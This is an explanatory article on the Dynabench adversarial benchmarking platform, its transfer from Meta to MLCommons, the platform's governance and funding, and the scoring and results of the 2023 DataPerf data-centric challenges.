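# Dynabench's move from Meta to MLCommons and the DataPerf challenges

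## What was Dynabench at Facebook, and what kind of body is MLCommons?

Dynabench is an open-source web platform for testing AI models on examples that people write to make the models fail. Facebook's AI research lab launched it on 24 September 2020. Facebook took the name Meta in 2021, so the lab appears as Facebook AI in older documents and as Meta AI in newer ones. Around 2022 the platform passed to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and academics. MLCommons also runs MLPerf, a family of benchmarks, or standard tests, that compare how fast computer systems train and run AI models. After taking over Dynabench, MLCommons used it to host DataPerf, a set of contests in which entrants compete on data instead of models.

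### Why fixed tests disappoint

In 2020, researchers normally tested language models by publishing thousands of questions with agreed answers and ranking the models by the share they got right. Such tests were becoming obsolete faster. According to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), machines took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), about six years to pass people on ImageNet (a set of labelled photographs), and about one year on GLUE (a collection of language tasks). Researchers call this saturation. Once the best models all score near the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them and someone has to build a new one.

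A high score on a benchmark often did not mean that a model had the skill being tested. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), the paper that sets out the platform's aims, describes models that beat the human score on a benchmark but failed on simple examples from outside it. One cause is overfitting. When everyone tunes models against the same public questions, scores rise for reasons that do not carry over to new questions. Another is annotator artifacts, which are habits of the people who wrote the test that give away the answers. For instance, in tests that pair pictures with questions, the answer to "how many" is so often "2" that a model can guess it without the picture. In a well-known Stanford test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model can do well using only the second sentence.

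### One round, step by step

Facebook's remedy was dynamic adversarial data collection. In each round, people try to come up with examples that make the current model fail, and researchers use those examples to test or train the next model. Here is an invented case from sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral.

1. The researchers in charge of the task choose a target model, say the best sentiment classifier of the day, and connect it to a web page.
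2. An annotator tries to write a positive hotel review that the model will get wrong, and types: "I came determined to complain about this place and they gave me nothing to work with."
3. The model's label comes back almost at once: negative, with high probability. The annotator adds a note on the likely reason, which is the word "complain".
4. Other people read the review and label it themselves. If they agree that it is positive, it counts as a validated model error. If they also read it as negative, the annotator has only written a confusing review, and it does not count.
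5. After some thousands of examples the researchers publish the data and train a better model on it. That model becomes the new target. The "complain" trick should now fail more often, and annotators have to find another.

The score for a round is the validated model error rate, which is the number of validated errors divided by the total number of examples. If annotators write 1,000 reviews, the model gets 400 wrong, and validators confirm 350 of those errors, then the rate is 35%. A lower rate means the model is harder to fool, but the rate also depends on who the annotators were and how hard they tried. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing rates across tasks because the web pages and target models differed. The same caution applies to rounds of a single task if the annotators change.

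### The platform Facebook ran

Dynabench opened with four tasks, all in English. Academics owned the tasks, meaning they designed the data collection and set the rules, and Facebook paid for annotators, though one owner, Sebastian Riedel of University College London (UCL), also worked at Facebook. The owners' names in the table come from the anniversary post by Facebook AI (2021), and the figures, which date from April 2021, come from Kiela and colleagues.

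| Task | Owners | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | Nie and Bansal, University of North Carolina | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering (find the answer in a passage) | Bartolo, Stenetorp and Riedel, UCL | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | Geiger and Potts, Stanford | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
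| Hate speech detection | Vidgen, Alan Turing Institute; Waseem Talat, Sheffield and Simon Fraser | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

People fooled the models with between a third and just under half of their examples, and Kiela and colleagues concluded that language processing was far from solved. They were judging the models of the time, such as RoBERTa, so their conclusion doesn't apply to current ones. Not all of the roughly 268,000 examples came from the new website. The inference task started from three rounds of an earlier dataset, Adversarial NLI, and the first round of question answering also predated the website.

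The best evidence that the cycle improved models comes from the hate speech task. Its owners hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online), and retrained the model after each round. The model's error rate fell over four rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate diagnostic test set. The HateCheck score is stronger evidence than the falling error rate, because the analysts had not written HateCheck to suit the model.

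Kiela and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. People trying to trick a model write odd sentences, and a dataset full of them may drift away from ordinary language. In earlier question-answering experiments, training only on adversarial questions made models worse at normal ones, although training on both kinds together avoided the loss. Annotators may also fixate on one flaw of one model, so that later models lose abilities that earlier ones had. Kiela and colleagues propose continuing to test on all the old rounds to address this. They cannot guarantee that examples that defeat today's model will be hard for a differently built one tomorrow, so they recommend using several models as targets at once and hoping that they are representative.

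The process is also expensive. An example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary datasets for the same task, and the price goes up as models improve. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers fooled the model less than one time in ten. (This is hard to reconcile with the 33% in the table unless the two figures count attempts differently, and the paper does not explain the gap.) The launch post's claim that the process could not saturate is right in the narrow sense that people can always start another round. But at that success rate, each useful example takes at least ten attempts, and at some point nobody will want to pay for it. Kiela and colleagues call the extra expense a research bet, because the examples might be worth more and the datasets might last longer.

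A test that changes every round also makes it hard to compare last year's model with this year's. Facebook dealt with this in 2021 by adding Dynaboard. Researchers uploaded the model itself instead of a file of its predictions, and the platform ran every model on the same data and the same virtual hardware. When new data came in, it could run the old models again. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes five measures: accuracy or its equivalent for the task, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. The fairness test swaps "he" for "they", or "James" for "Jamal", and checks whether the model's output changes. The robustness test does the same with typing errors and paraphrases. The Dynascore combines all five measures into a single number used to rank the models. Accuracy gets half the weight by default, but visitors can adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

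Ma and colleagues admit that the fairness measure is crude and say they preferred it to having none. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a question-answering leaderboard that shows how crude it is. Of the ten entries, the one with the best fairness score, 95.97, was a dummy that always returned the entire passage as its answer, presumably because ignoring the question kept its answer stable. It scored 5.99 out of 100 for accuracy.

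Dynatask, the other big addition, came out on 24 September 2021, a year to the day after the launch. Until then, creating a new task had taken months of coding with the Dynabench team. Now a task owner could write a short configuration file specifying the model's inputs, its expected outputs and how to score them, and the software generated the leaderboard and the web pages for writing and checking examples. The service was free, but an administrator had to approve each proposal, and owners had to find and pay their own annotators. Owners could also run their own evaluation servers, so that no single organisation would have to pay for hosting every model.

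Dynabench also let entrants upload training data instead of a model. The platform then trained a model on the data and scored it. The DataPerf group at MLCommons was already using this option for an image-labelling task by April 2022. The organisers of the 2021 Workshop on Machine Translation used only Dynabench's leaderboard and model uploads, with no adversarial data collection, to rank systems from Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent, Facebook and others on more than 10,000 language pairs. Dynabench therefore began to change from a place where people try to fool models into a general host for contests while it was still at Facebook.

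Facebook AI counted 400,000 raw examples on Dynabench by September 2021. In April 2022, Tristan Thrush and colleagues counted 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowdworkers, as well as 24 tasks (some of them private) and 589 uploaded models. Thrush and Douwe Kiela had left Facebook by then for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Their co-authors included Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and the president of MLCommons.

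### MLCommons

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a series of speed tests for machine learning. Engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley met in February 2018 to plan a common test, and on 2 May, according to the history in MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles*, they launched MLPerf Training. It measures how fast a system can train a model to a set level of accuracy. MLPerf Inference, which covers running models that are already trained, followed in 2019. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) reports that by the end of 2020, chip makers, server makers and others had submitted over 2,000 results, and the best time for training ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, had improved more than 13-fold. The series is still running, and Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026) announces NVIDIA's results in version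 6.1.

MLPerf measures a machine's speed at a fixed accuracy, while Dynabench is used to find a model's mistakes. The MLPerf group set up MLCommons on 3 December 2020, partly as a "durable home for MLPerf", as Cheng, Cunniff and colleagues put it in their launch message to members. The new body would also publish datasets, spread good engineering practice and extend its benchmarks from speed to accuracy. Its first large dataset contained more than 80,000 hours of recorded speech. Dynabench, as a platform for collecting test data, fitted these plans much better than it would have fitted MLPerf alone.

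The membership still leaned heavily towards hardware. Clarke, in *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf*, lists about forty founding organisations, plus researchers from six universities. Most of the organisations made chips and computers, and the others included Facebook AI, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba. MLCommons now has more than 125 members. Many of them compete with one another, and MLCommons reports changes in its membership to the US government. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, it does so because, under certain conditions, filing limits the damages members could owe in an antitrust suit to actual damages.

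MLCommons is a non-profit, but for tax purposes it is a business league, like a chamber of commerce, rather than a charity. It is funded by its members and sponsors. The filings in ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* show revenue of $1.4 million in 2020, $3.0 million in 2022 and $7.8 million in 2024. They list donations in only one of those five years, $100,000 in 2022. Sponsorship brought in $4.4 million of the 2024 revenue and membership dues $3.1 million, according to a copy of that year's return on Siviq, a site that republishes such documents. The association had no employees in 2024 and used contractors for its engineering and its executive director. Its nine directors were unpaid and each worked between one and three and a half hours a week.

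MLCommons charges companies with 500 or more staff $90,000 a year, according to its *Get Involved*, up from $75,000 on the older price list in its *Join Our Community*. Both lists add a joining fee equal to the annual fee. Smaller companies pay $18,000 on the newer list. University faculty join free and can vote, while large non-profits and government bodies pay the full $90,000 and cannot. The academics most likely to use Dynabench could therefore have a say for free, and the money came from companies, most of which had presumably joined for MLPerf.

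The founding board of MLCommons had representatives of Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and NVIDIA, together with Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard. The following June, MLCommons added people from Graphcore, Myrtle.ai and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2021). Facebook's seat belonged to Carole-Jean Wu, whom MLCommons' *Leadership* describes as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research. Tax filings list her as a vice president of the association in every year from 2020 to 2024. Dynabench therefore moved to a body whose board already included its maker, as one member among several. Wu's field is computer architecture, and her seat on the board is not evidence that she arranged the transfer.

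## How did Dynabench pass to MLCommons, and who has run it since?

MLCommons took over Dynabench between late June and 8 September 2022. Neither side seems to have published a transfer agreement, and MLCommons did not date its announcement, so these dates come from other documents.

### Dating the transfer

The Dynabench team was working with MLCommons well before MLCommons took over the platform. In late 2021, MLCommons invited researchers to join DataPerf, naming Meta among the contributors and the makers of Dynabench among the teams behind the project. In April 2022, Thrush and colleagues were still directing readers to Facebook's code repository and a Facebook email address, although DataPerf already had a task on the platform.

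On 22 July 2022 the DataPerf group held a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. *DataPerf*, the workshop proposal by Aroyo, Ardalani and colleagues, mentions the initiatives at MLCommons and then "others including Dynabench", as if Dynabench still belonged elsewhere. They presumably wrote it some months before the event. The programme included a five-minute talk by Kiela, *Dynabench &lt;3 DataPerf* (2022), where "<3" is a heart. The two projects were clearly on good terms, but the title doesn't show whether the transfer had happened yet.

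MLCommons announced the move between June and 8 September 2022, judging by the order of headlines in its *News*. The list runs from newest to oldest and places "MLCommons Adopts the Dynabench Platform" between the results of MLPerf Training v2.0 and those of MLPerf Inference v2.1. insideHPC's *MLPerf Results Highlight More Capable ML Training* (2022) reported the training results in June, and insideHPC's *MLCommons* (2022) dates the inference results to 8 September. Just before the Dynabench announcement, MLCommons published a post on dynamic adversarial data collection, so it was already explaining the method to its readers when it adopted the platform.

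The old repository of Kiela and colleagues at Facebook now has a notice that Dynabench "has transitioned to ML Commons", with a link to a new repository and a request to send all bug reports and code changes there. The website kept its old address.

MLCommons said in the announcement that it had formed a Dynabench Working Group to develop the platform for testing datasets, models and "data-centric algorithms", meaning methods for choosing or improving data. It wanted Dynabench to define standard measures for companies and researchers to compete on in machine-learning software, as MLPerf had done for hardware. It counted over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. The number of examples is consistent with the count that Thrush and colleagues had published in April. They had also counted about three times as many crowdworkers as MLCommons had registered users, so most of the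 crowdworkers probably never registered.

MLCommons mistakenly wrote in its announcement that Facebook had launched Dynabench in 2018. Meta AI published its launch post on 24 September 2020. The same announcement correctly gives 2018 as the year MLPerf began, so the writer may have mixed up the two.

### Why Meta gave it up

Meta doesn't appear to have given a reason. The announcement includes no statement from the company, and the notice on the old repository only redirects programmers. Three events around that time may have contributed, but there is no proof that any of them did.

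Kiela and Thrush had already left for Hugging Face, which may help explain why Meta gave Dynabench away. But if their move had also determined where it went, Hugging Face would have been the obvious new home, since it had its own service for evaluating models. Kiela presented that service alongside Dynabench in a conference talk, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (2022). The last slide before his thanks was "Teaming up with ML Commons and DataPerf".

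Meta also reorganised its AI work that summer. On 2 June, in Meta AI's *Building with AI across all of Meta* (2022), chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth announced that the company would break up its central AI organisation and move most of the teams into product groups. FAIR, the research lab that had made Dynabench, moved into Reality Labs Research, and the head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, was leaving. Bosworth did not mention Dynabench, and he promised that FAIR's mission would stay the same. MLCommons announced the adoption within about three months, but the Dynabench team had been working with MLCommons for around half a year by then, so the reorganisation can't have started the relationship, though it may have sped up the adoption.

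The third possible reason for the move is cost. In April 2022 most task owners were still using the central server to run and evaluate models, and Facebook presumably paid for it. Thrush and colleagues wrote that they wanted to spread the hosting bill, which is the closest anyone on the team came to stating a motive in writing, but they were explaining a software feature, not a plan to leave Facebook.

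MLCommons' reasons are much clearer. It had promised a series of DataPerf contests for 2022 and needed somewhere to run them. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial contest that drew 2,500 submissions. The contest's organisers found that training a model on every entrant's data used a lot of computing power, memory and bandwidth, and concluded that such contests needed their own infrastructure. Dynabench's option for uploading training data already provided some of that infrastructure.

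### Who decides

At Facebook, the people running Dynabench decided which tasks to add and had few rules for doing so. Thrush and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they talked to each person who proposed a task, had so far planned to accept every proposal that wasn't spam, and were still working out a procedure.

MLCommons leaves such decisions to working groups, which mostly consist of volunteers from member companies and universities. In a presentation from the time of its founding, MLCommons said that each group must follow the association's bylaws, working-group policy and code of conduct. Each must also have two co-chairs and keep brief minutes on a template with a legal disclaimer at the top. Groups should prefer "grudging consensus" to votes of 51 to 49, especially on big decisions. MLCommons wanted it to be very easy to start an experimental group, with a more thorough review before it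 fully endorsed the group's work. It also planned to close inactive groups.

According to the same presentation, most groups were members-only, but MLCommons would find a way around this for newer groups with many participants who might not be ready to join. Dynabench seems to have benefited from that kind of flexibility. According to MLCommons' *Dynabench Working Group* page, from around the end of 2022, anyone could ask to join the mailing list, and the documents and minutes were in a public folder. The group met for half an hour every Thursday. Its listed tasks were to produce a development roadmap, work on the platform and support users. People had to sign an agreement with MLCommons before contributing code.

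The group's statement of purpose was close to the one Facebook had used, but MLCommons added a sentence about supporting other benchmarks, such as those that measure how efficient algorithms are.

The chairs changed more than the wording did. The table gives the ones MLCommons named at three points, with their employers at the time.

| When | Group | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2022 | Dynabench | Douwe Kiela (Hugging Face), Adina Williams (Meta) |
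| April 2023 | Dynabench | Max Bartolo (Cohere), as a co-chair |
| Around the start of 2024 | Data-centric Machine Learning Research | Lilith Bat-Leah (Mod Op), Max Bartolo (Cohere), Praveen Paritosh (Google) |

The first two chairs, Kiela and Williams, both came from Facebook's team. Kiela's biography on the group's page still described him as a Facebook researcher, although he had left months before. Williams was a Facebook researcher at the time and gave a Facebook address as her contact. MLCommons introduced Bartolo as a co-chair of the Dynabench group in *Community Meeting 1Q23* (2023), its slides from a members' meeting on 20 April 2023. He led work on language models at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and taught at UCL. He had also worked at Meta AI and built the question-answering task that Dynabench launched with. It is unclear whether Williams stayed on as the other chair.

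Meta therefore had some influence after the transfer, but less each year. It had a co-chair in the group at first, but by about the start of 2024 none of the chairs worked at Meta. It kept the MLCommons board seat it had held since the organization's founding. The version of the DataPerf paper presented in 2023 listed 45 authors, including four from Meta and four from Google. Neither the announcement nor the group's rules gave Meta a veto or any other special right over the platform.

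Owning the original code would not have given much control over Dynabench either. Dynabench had been open source from the start, and the present version has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish software if they keep the copyright notice. MLCommons could have copied the code without asking. But it needed Meta's cooperation to get the web address, user accounts and stored examples, which were probably the main things transferred.

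### Who does the engineering, and who pays

Besides volunteer chairs to decide its purpose, a platform needs people to keep its servers running. Mazumder and colleagues list both MLCommons and Factored as employers of David Jurado, Rafael Mosquera and Juan Ciro. Factored supplies other firms with data and machine-learning engineers. Before the transfer, it had worked with MLCommons on two large collections of recorded speech released in late 2021.

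The DataPerf paper describes the main changes to Dynabench after the move and credits them to the project as a whole: new types of submission, new ways to score them, and server capacity that grows with use. Jurado, Mosquera and Ciro are the only authors affiliated with both MLCommons and Factored, and MLCommons has generally hired contractors for its engineering, so they most likely did much of the programming, with MLCommons paying Factored for their time. This is an inference from a list of affiliations, and MLCommons has not published a contract or a budget for Dynabench. At the April 2023 meeting, MLCommons welcomed a "new software engineering firm" without naming it. The description doesn't fit Factored very well, because MLCommons had been working with Factored since at least 2021.

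If this is right, the money came from MLCommons' dues and sponsorship, and so mostly from companies that had presumably joined for MLPerf. MLPerf can fund itself because, as the founding presentation shows, a chip maker that wants to publish an official MLPerf result has to join and pay dues. Dynabench brought in no dues this way, because researchers could use it without joining. The announcement's comparison with MLPerf was therefore reasonable as a technical ambition, but it left out the commercial interest that had made MLPerf work.

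Mazumder and colleagues nevertheless promised that MLCommons would host and maintain both Dynabench and DataPerf, and would keep each leaderboard open to new entries after its contest ended. They presented DataPerf as a lasting programme and made the working group responsible for maintaining it.

Dynabench already had a minor place in the April 2023 meeting. Sixteen working groups and task forces had slides with updates on their work, and DataPerf had a separate afternoon session, but Dynabench had no update of its own. It appeared on the slide that introduced Bartolo and again in the DataPerf session, as the site where the contests were running. A slide that matched each part of machine learning to a working group listed DataPerf for data and did not include Dynabench. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, a post about the 2023 contests, similarly describes Dynabench as an open-source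 project hosted by MLCommons and "focused on enabling data-centric leaderboards", which would have been an odd summary of the site when Facebook launched it less than three years earlier.

### The merger with DataPerf

MLCommons formalized this relationship by merging the two working groups into one, called Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR). The announcement is undated, but in it MLCommons refers to a "recent NeurIPS 2023 paper", and that conference takes place in December, so the merger probably happened around the turn of 2024. The new group would keep running DataPerf and other Dynabench contests. MLCommons also announced new collaborations with NASA, the University of Texas at Austin, and two projects that assemble very large training datasets, Common Crawl and DataComp. It mentioned Meta only in a long list of institutions whose researchers had contributed to earlier contests.

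Of the merged group's three chairs, Bartolo came from the original Dynabench, and Bat-Leah and Paritosh came from DataPerf. Bat-Leah was a vice president at Mod Op, a consulting and marketing firm, and had spent most of her career handling data for legal cases. In April 2023 MLCommons had given her an award for volunteer work that included building DataPerf's web page and organising a workshop. Paritosh, a Google researcher who had designed systems for collecting human judgements on a large scale, had been part of DataPerf since its early days.

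MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, the group's own page, lists separate goals for the two projects. The Dynabench goals are to support existing tasks, add three new ones a year (including a major one on a subject such as safety), help academics use the platform, and improve it for experiments with large language models. Three a year is modest compared with Dynabench's first 19 months at Facebook, when it grew from four tasks to 24, though some of those were private and probably needed little attention from anyone else.

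The goals that the projects share are more revealing:

- find a "sustainable funding model for ongoing research"
- work out how to manage Dynabench as a product
- define how the group decides whether to accept a new challenge
- set up a standard way of promoting challenges and getting people to take part

One might expect a platform to have settled all four by its fourth year. Thrush and colleagues had described the rules for accepting tasks as unfinished in April 2022, and the list suggests that they still were after the merger. The funding goal seems at odds with the DataPerf paper's promise of long-term support. It means that Dynabench's own chairs didn't think they could rely on whatever was keeping it going at the time, though it doesn't prove that the money was about to run out. Other MLCommons projects had the same worry. The medical group, which had far more outside partners, told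 the April 2023 meeting that it needed to "identify sustainability model" and was considering research grants.

The merged group also planned to meet less often, for an hour on the second and fourth Thursdays of the month. The Dynabench group alone had once set aside roughly that much time, and the merged group had two projects to discuss.

### Where the platform stood in 2026

Programmers were still changing Dynabench's code after the merger. Copies of MLCommons' code listings show that its Dynabench repository was updated on 31 January 2025 and was still among its most recently updated repositories late that July. It is hard to tell how substantial the changes were, because an update can be anything from a new feature to a corrected typo. The documentation was in worse shape. In a June 2024 copy of the code, the guides for people working on the evaluation server and the website are both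 labelled "Possibly Outdated". New engineers, and outside groups that wanted to run their own version, would have needed those two guides in particular.

In September 2026 the main menu of MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, still listed the data-centric group under research. The menu also listed twelve benchmarks, most of them versions of MLPerf, along with AILuminate, a newer test of AI safety. Neither Dynabench nor DataPerf was among the benchmarks, and the examples people had written on Dynabench were not among the five datasets MLCommons offered. The omission of both projects from the benchmarks suggests that MLCommons no longer saw them as projects to show visitors, though a menu is weak evidence of how active a group is.

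In July 2026, Meta's AI website still had a page for Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues had built at the company. The page had instructions for writing examples and uploading a model's predictions, but it did not mention MLCommons.

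## What did the DataPerf challenges measure, and how did Dynabench score them?

Four of the DataPerf challenges of 2023 measured how much entrants could improve a model by changing only its training data. The organisers fixed the model and the training procedure, entrants decided which examples to use, correct or buy, and Dynabench scored the result and put it on a public leaderboard. In a fifth challenge, Adversarial Nibbler, people look for safe-seeming prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. It relied on human judges.

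### A trial run with Roman numerals

The format came from the Data-Centric AI competition, which Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, announced in June 2021. Entrants received 1,500 images of handwritten Roman numerals and an image classifier they could not change, according to *How We Won the First Data-centric AI Competition* by the winning team, GoDataDriven. They could remove, relabel and add images, up to a total of 10,000.

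Ng reports in *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!* that 489 individuals and teams submitted 2,458 datasets. The original data gave an accuracy of 64.4%. Mazumder and colleagues report that entrants raised this to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for people. Ng puts the winners slightly higher, between 86.0% and 86.4%, and neither account explains the difference. On either figure, better data closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the original accuracy and human accuracy.

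The best results came from choosing pictures carefully and augmenting them, which means adding altered copies. The organisers had expected the winners to be those who found and fixed wrong labels. Successful entrants tended to follow the same loop: pick some seed pictures, augment them, train the model, group its similar mistakes, and use those groups to pick the next seeds.

### The data ratchet and the new code

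In their July 2022 preprint, Mazumder and colleagues planned six types of benchmark: building a training set, building a test set, selecting examples, finding wrong labels, estimating what a dataset is worth before buying it, and finding groups of examples on which a model does badly. They wanted to apply each type to several tasks, such as recognising images or spoken words.

The contests were supposed to build on one another in what Mazumder and colleagues called a data ratchet. For example, one contest might produce photographs that image classifiers get wrong. Entrants in a second contest would then look for training data that helps classifiers get them right, and once they did, the first contest would start again with the improved models. A possible starting point already existed in CATS4ML, an earlier contest whose entrants found 15,000 confusing photographs. Independent checks confirmed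 that about two-thirds of them fooled leading classifiers. Those classifiers scored close to 90% on ordinary tests but 0% on this one, because it was deliberately built from photographs they got wrong.

This is close to Dynabench's original cycle, except that a second group of contestants improves the model. But the 2023 challenges couldn't work this way. Four of them concerned training data for classifiers, and Adversarial Nibbler collected test prompts for image generators, so no training-data challenge had a matching test-data challenge.

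Dynabench needed three changes to host the challenges. The first was support for new kinds of submission, such as a list of chosen training examples, an order in which to check labels, or a plan for spending a budget. In the debugging challenge, entrants could also upload a program packaged with everything it needed to run.

The second was a set of software adaptors. Dynabench's original code was built around language tasks, and the adaptors let an organiser connect a custom scoring program and show its results on the leaderboard. The third was serverless computing, which uses cloud capacity as submissions arrive instead of keeping a fixed number of machines running.

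The organisers also gave entrants the scoring programs for the four automatic challenges. DataPerf's *Training Set Cleaning*, the entrants' guide to the debugging challenge, advises them to test their methods on their own computers and submit to Dynabench only when satisfied with them. Local testing cut the platform's computing costs, but it also meant that entrants had the test data, or enough of it to score their own methods.

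The challenges ran from 30 March to 26 May 2023. MLCommons called them version 0.5 and offered winners a chance to present their work at ICML 2023 and publish it in a new journal on data for machine learning.

### Choosing what to train on

Two of the challenges asked entrants to select a small training set from a large, messy pool. Both used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The formula is:

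F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 photographs show sushi, and a classifier labels 80 photographs as sushi, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 score is about 67%. A model can't get a high F1 by labeling every photograph as sushi, which would make its precision low, or by labeling only the clearest cases, which would make its recall low.

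The speech challenge tested keyword spotting, which means detecting particular words in recorded speech. It had five target words each in English, Portuguese and Indonesian. The English words were "episode", "job", "fifty", "route" and "restaurant". Software had cut the clips from longer recordings, so some were bad. The English pool had 3,932 clips of the target words and 10,000 clips of other words, from which entrants could choose at most 25 or 60 in total, depending on the version of the task. The evaluation then trained ten models on the chosen clips, each with a different random seed, so that a single lucky run would count for less.

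The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five words and for a sixth category, "none of these". Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the English test had 733 clips of target words and 30,000 of other words. A model that always answered "none of these" would be right 97.6% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 16 out of 100. The same imbalance probably helps explain why even good entries scored below 50. If a model recognised every target word but also raised a false alarm on 5% of the other clips, it would have about two false alarms for every real word.

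The organisers' baseline scored 42.23 across the three languages. A team from Cleanlab, a company that makes tools for finding bad data, won with 46.76, according to MLCommons' announcement. The team judged each clip with models that had not been trained on it, and used the predicted probabilities to decide which clips to keep.

In the vision challenge, entrants chose photographs to train three yes-or-no classifiers, one each for cupcakes, hawks and sushi. The photographs came from Open Images, a large public collection, and had weak labels, which are easy to produce and often wrong. The code repository from Mazumder and colleagues lists the measure as mean average precision, but MLCommons announced the results as mean F1.

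Paolo Climaco, a doctoral student at the University of Bonn, won with 81.00. He chose negative examples by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the picture least like those already chosen, so a few pictures can cover many of the things that are not a hawk. The second- and third-place entries, which scored 78.98 and 78.06, both used classifiers to sort the pool into likely positives and negatives before sampling from it.

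### Finding the wrong labels

The debugging challenge started with a training set in which some labels were wrong. Checking every label by hand would be expensive, so the task was to rank the examples by which should be checked first. The evaluation program went down the list, replaced each wrong label with the right one from a clean copy, and tested the model after each repair. It stopped when the model reached 95% of the accuracy it would have had with clean data, so if clean data gave 80%, the target was 76%.

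The score was the share of the training set that had to be checked before that point, so lower was better. Mazumder and colleagues report scores of 53.50% for checking the examples in their existing order, 51.75% for a random order, and 15.54% for a method called DataScope.

DataScope estimates how much each training example helps or harms the model. The simplest way to do this is to remove one example, retrain, and see how the accuracy changes. But if two near-identical pictures have the same wrong label, removing either one may change nothing, because the other is still there. DataScope therefore uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. For a training set of n examples, the value of an example x is:

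value(x) = (1/n) × the sum, over every subset S without x, of [U(S with x) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here U(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S, |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The value of x is the average change in accuracy from adding x to a subset, with every subset size weighted equally. Examples with wrong labels tend to get low or negative values, so they go to the top of the list.

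Calculating this directly is infeasible because 1,000 examples have about 10^301 subsets. In *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022) replace the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example by looking at the most similar ones in the training set. The exact values for such a classifier can be calculated without going through all the subsets. They found that their method, DataScope, was up to 10,000 times faster than methods based on random sampling, and about as good or better at finding harmful examples. However, the values describe the stand-in model and are not guaranteed to be right for the real one.

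DataScope was a demanding baseline, co-authored by Ce Zhang of ETH Zurich, one of the challenge's two organisers. The winning team, from the company Akridata, beat it by needing to check only 11.58% of the examples, or about 116 in the set of 1,000. Akridata combined Shapley values with an analysis of class imbalance and the model's weaknesses, and repeated the process several times. It did not publish its code, so other researchers can't build directly on the best result.

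### Buying data unseen

The acquisition challenge simulated a market in which sellers won't show their whole dataset before the sale. Entrants worked on five separate markets. Each seller gave them five sample records, summary statistics and a price list for any number of examples. They also had a fixed budget and the buyer's test data. They submitted the number of examples to buy from each seller, and the score was the accuracy of a text classifier trained on the purchases.

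The organisers, from Stanford and Meta, provided three baseline strategies: buying evenly from all the sellers, spending the whole budget on a seller chosen at random, and spending it all on a fixed seller. Buying evenly gave the highest accuracy of the three in all five markets, ranging from 73.2% to 77.1%. It beat the better of the other two by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

The entry with the highest score, 76.45%, spent the whole budget on one seller. Hanrui Lyu and Yifan Sun of Columbia University found that seller by brute force, submitting many plans to Dynabench and watching the scores. The rules allowed this, but MLCommons admitted it was "not a practical approach", since a real buyer can't buy a dataset, train on it and then return it. Feiyang Kang of Virginia Tech scored 76.17% by estimating which mixture of sellers' data would best match the buyer's. MLCommons declared the two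 entries joint winners.

MLCommons said the Columbia result was 7.92% better than "the baseline" but didn't identify the baseline. Buying evenly from the sellers averaged 75.1% over the five markets. If the winners' scores are also averages over those markets, the best entry was only about 1.3 points better than buying evenly, which requires no information about the sellers.

In a later joint paper, *Data Acquisition* (Chen, Acun and colleagues, 2025), the organisers and winners found that no submitted strategy was best in every market, and that it was still hard to tell good data from bad before buying it. Their survey of real marketplaces also suggests that buying data is harder in practice than in the challenge, since nine of the 14 data sellers and brokers they list do not publish their prices.

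### How much the results are worth

The table compares the best entries with the strongest baseline mentioned above or, for vision, with second place.

| Challenge | What entrants submitted | Score | Best entry | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech selection | Up to 25 or 60 clips | Macro F1 | 46.76 | 42.23 (baseline) |
| Vision selection | Training photographs | Mean F1 | 81.00 | 78.98 (second place) |
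| Debugging | Order for checking labels | Share checked (lower is better) | 11.58% | 15.54% (DataScope) |
| Data acquisition | Number of examples per seller | Accuracy | 76.45% | 75.1% (even buying) |

The debugging result is the most impressive of these, because it cut the work by a quarter compared with a method that was already good. MLCommons did not give the number of entrants, so it is hard to judge how strong the competition was in any of the four challenges. At least some entrants were insiders, such as Jonas Mueller, who led the Cleanlab team and co-wrote the DataPerf paper, although he did not organise the speech challenge.

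The models were also small, which made the contests cheap to run, and fixed, so any improvement had to come from the data. But a set of 25 clips that works well for one small classifier may not work well for another, and results at this scale are weak evidence about how to choose billions of documents for a language model.

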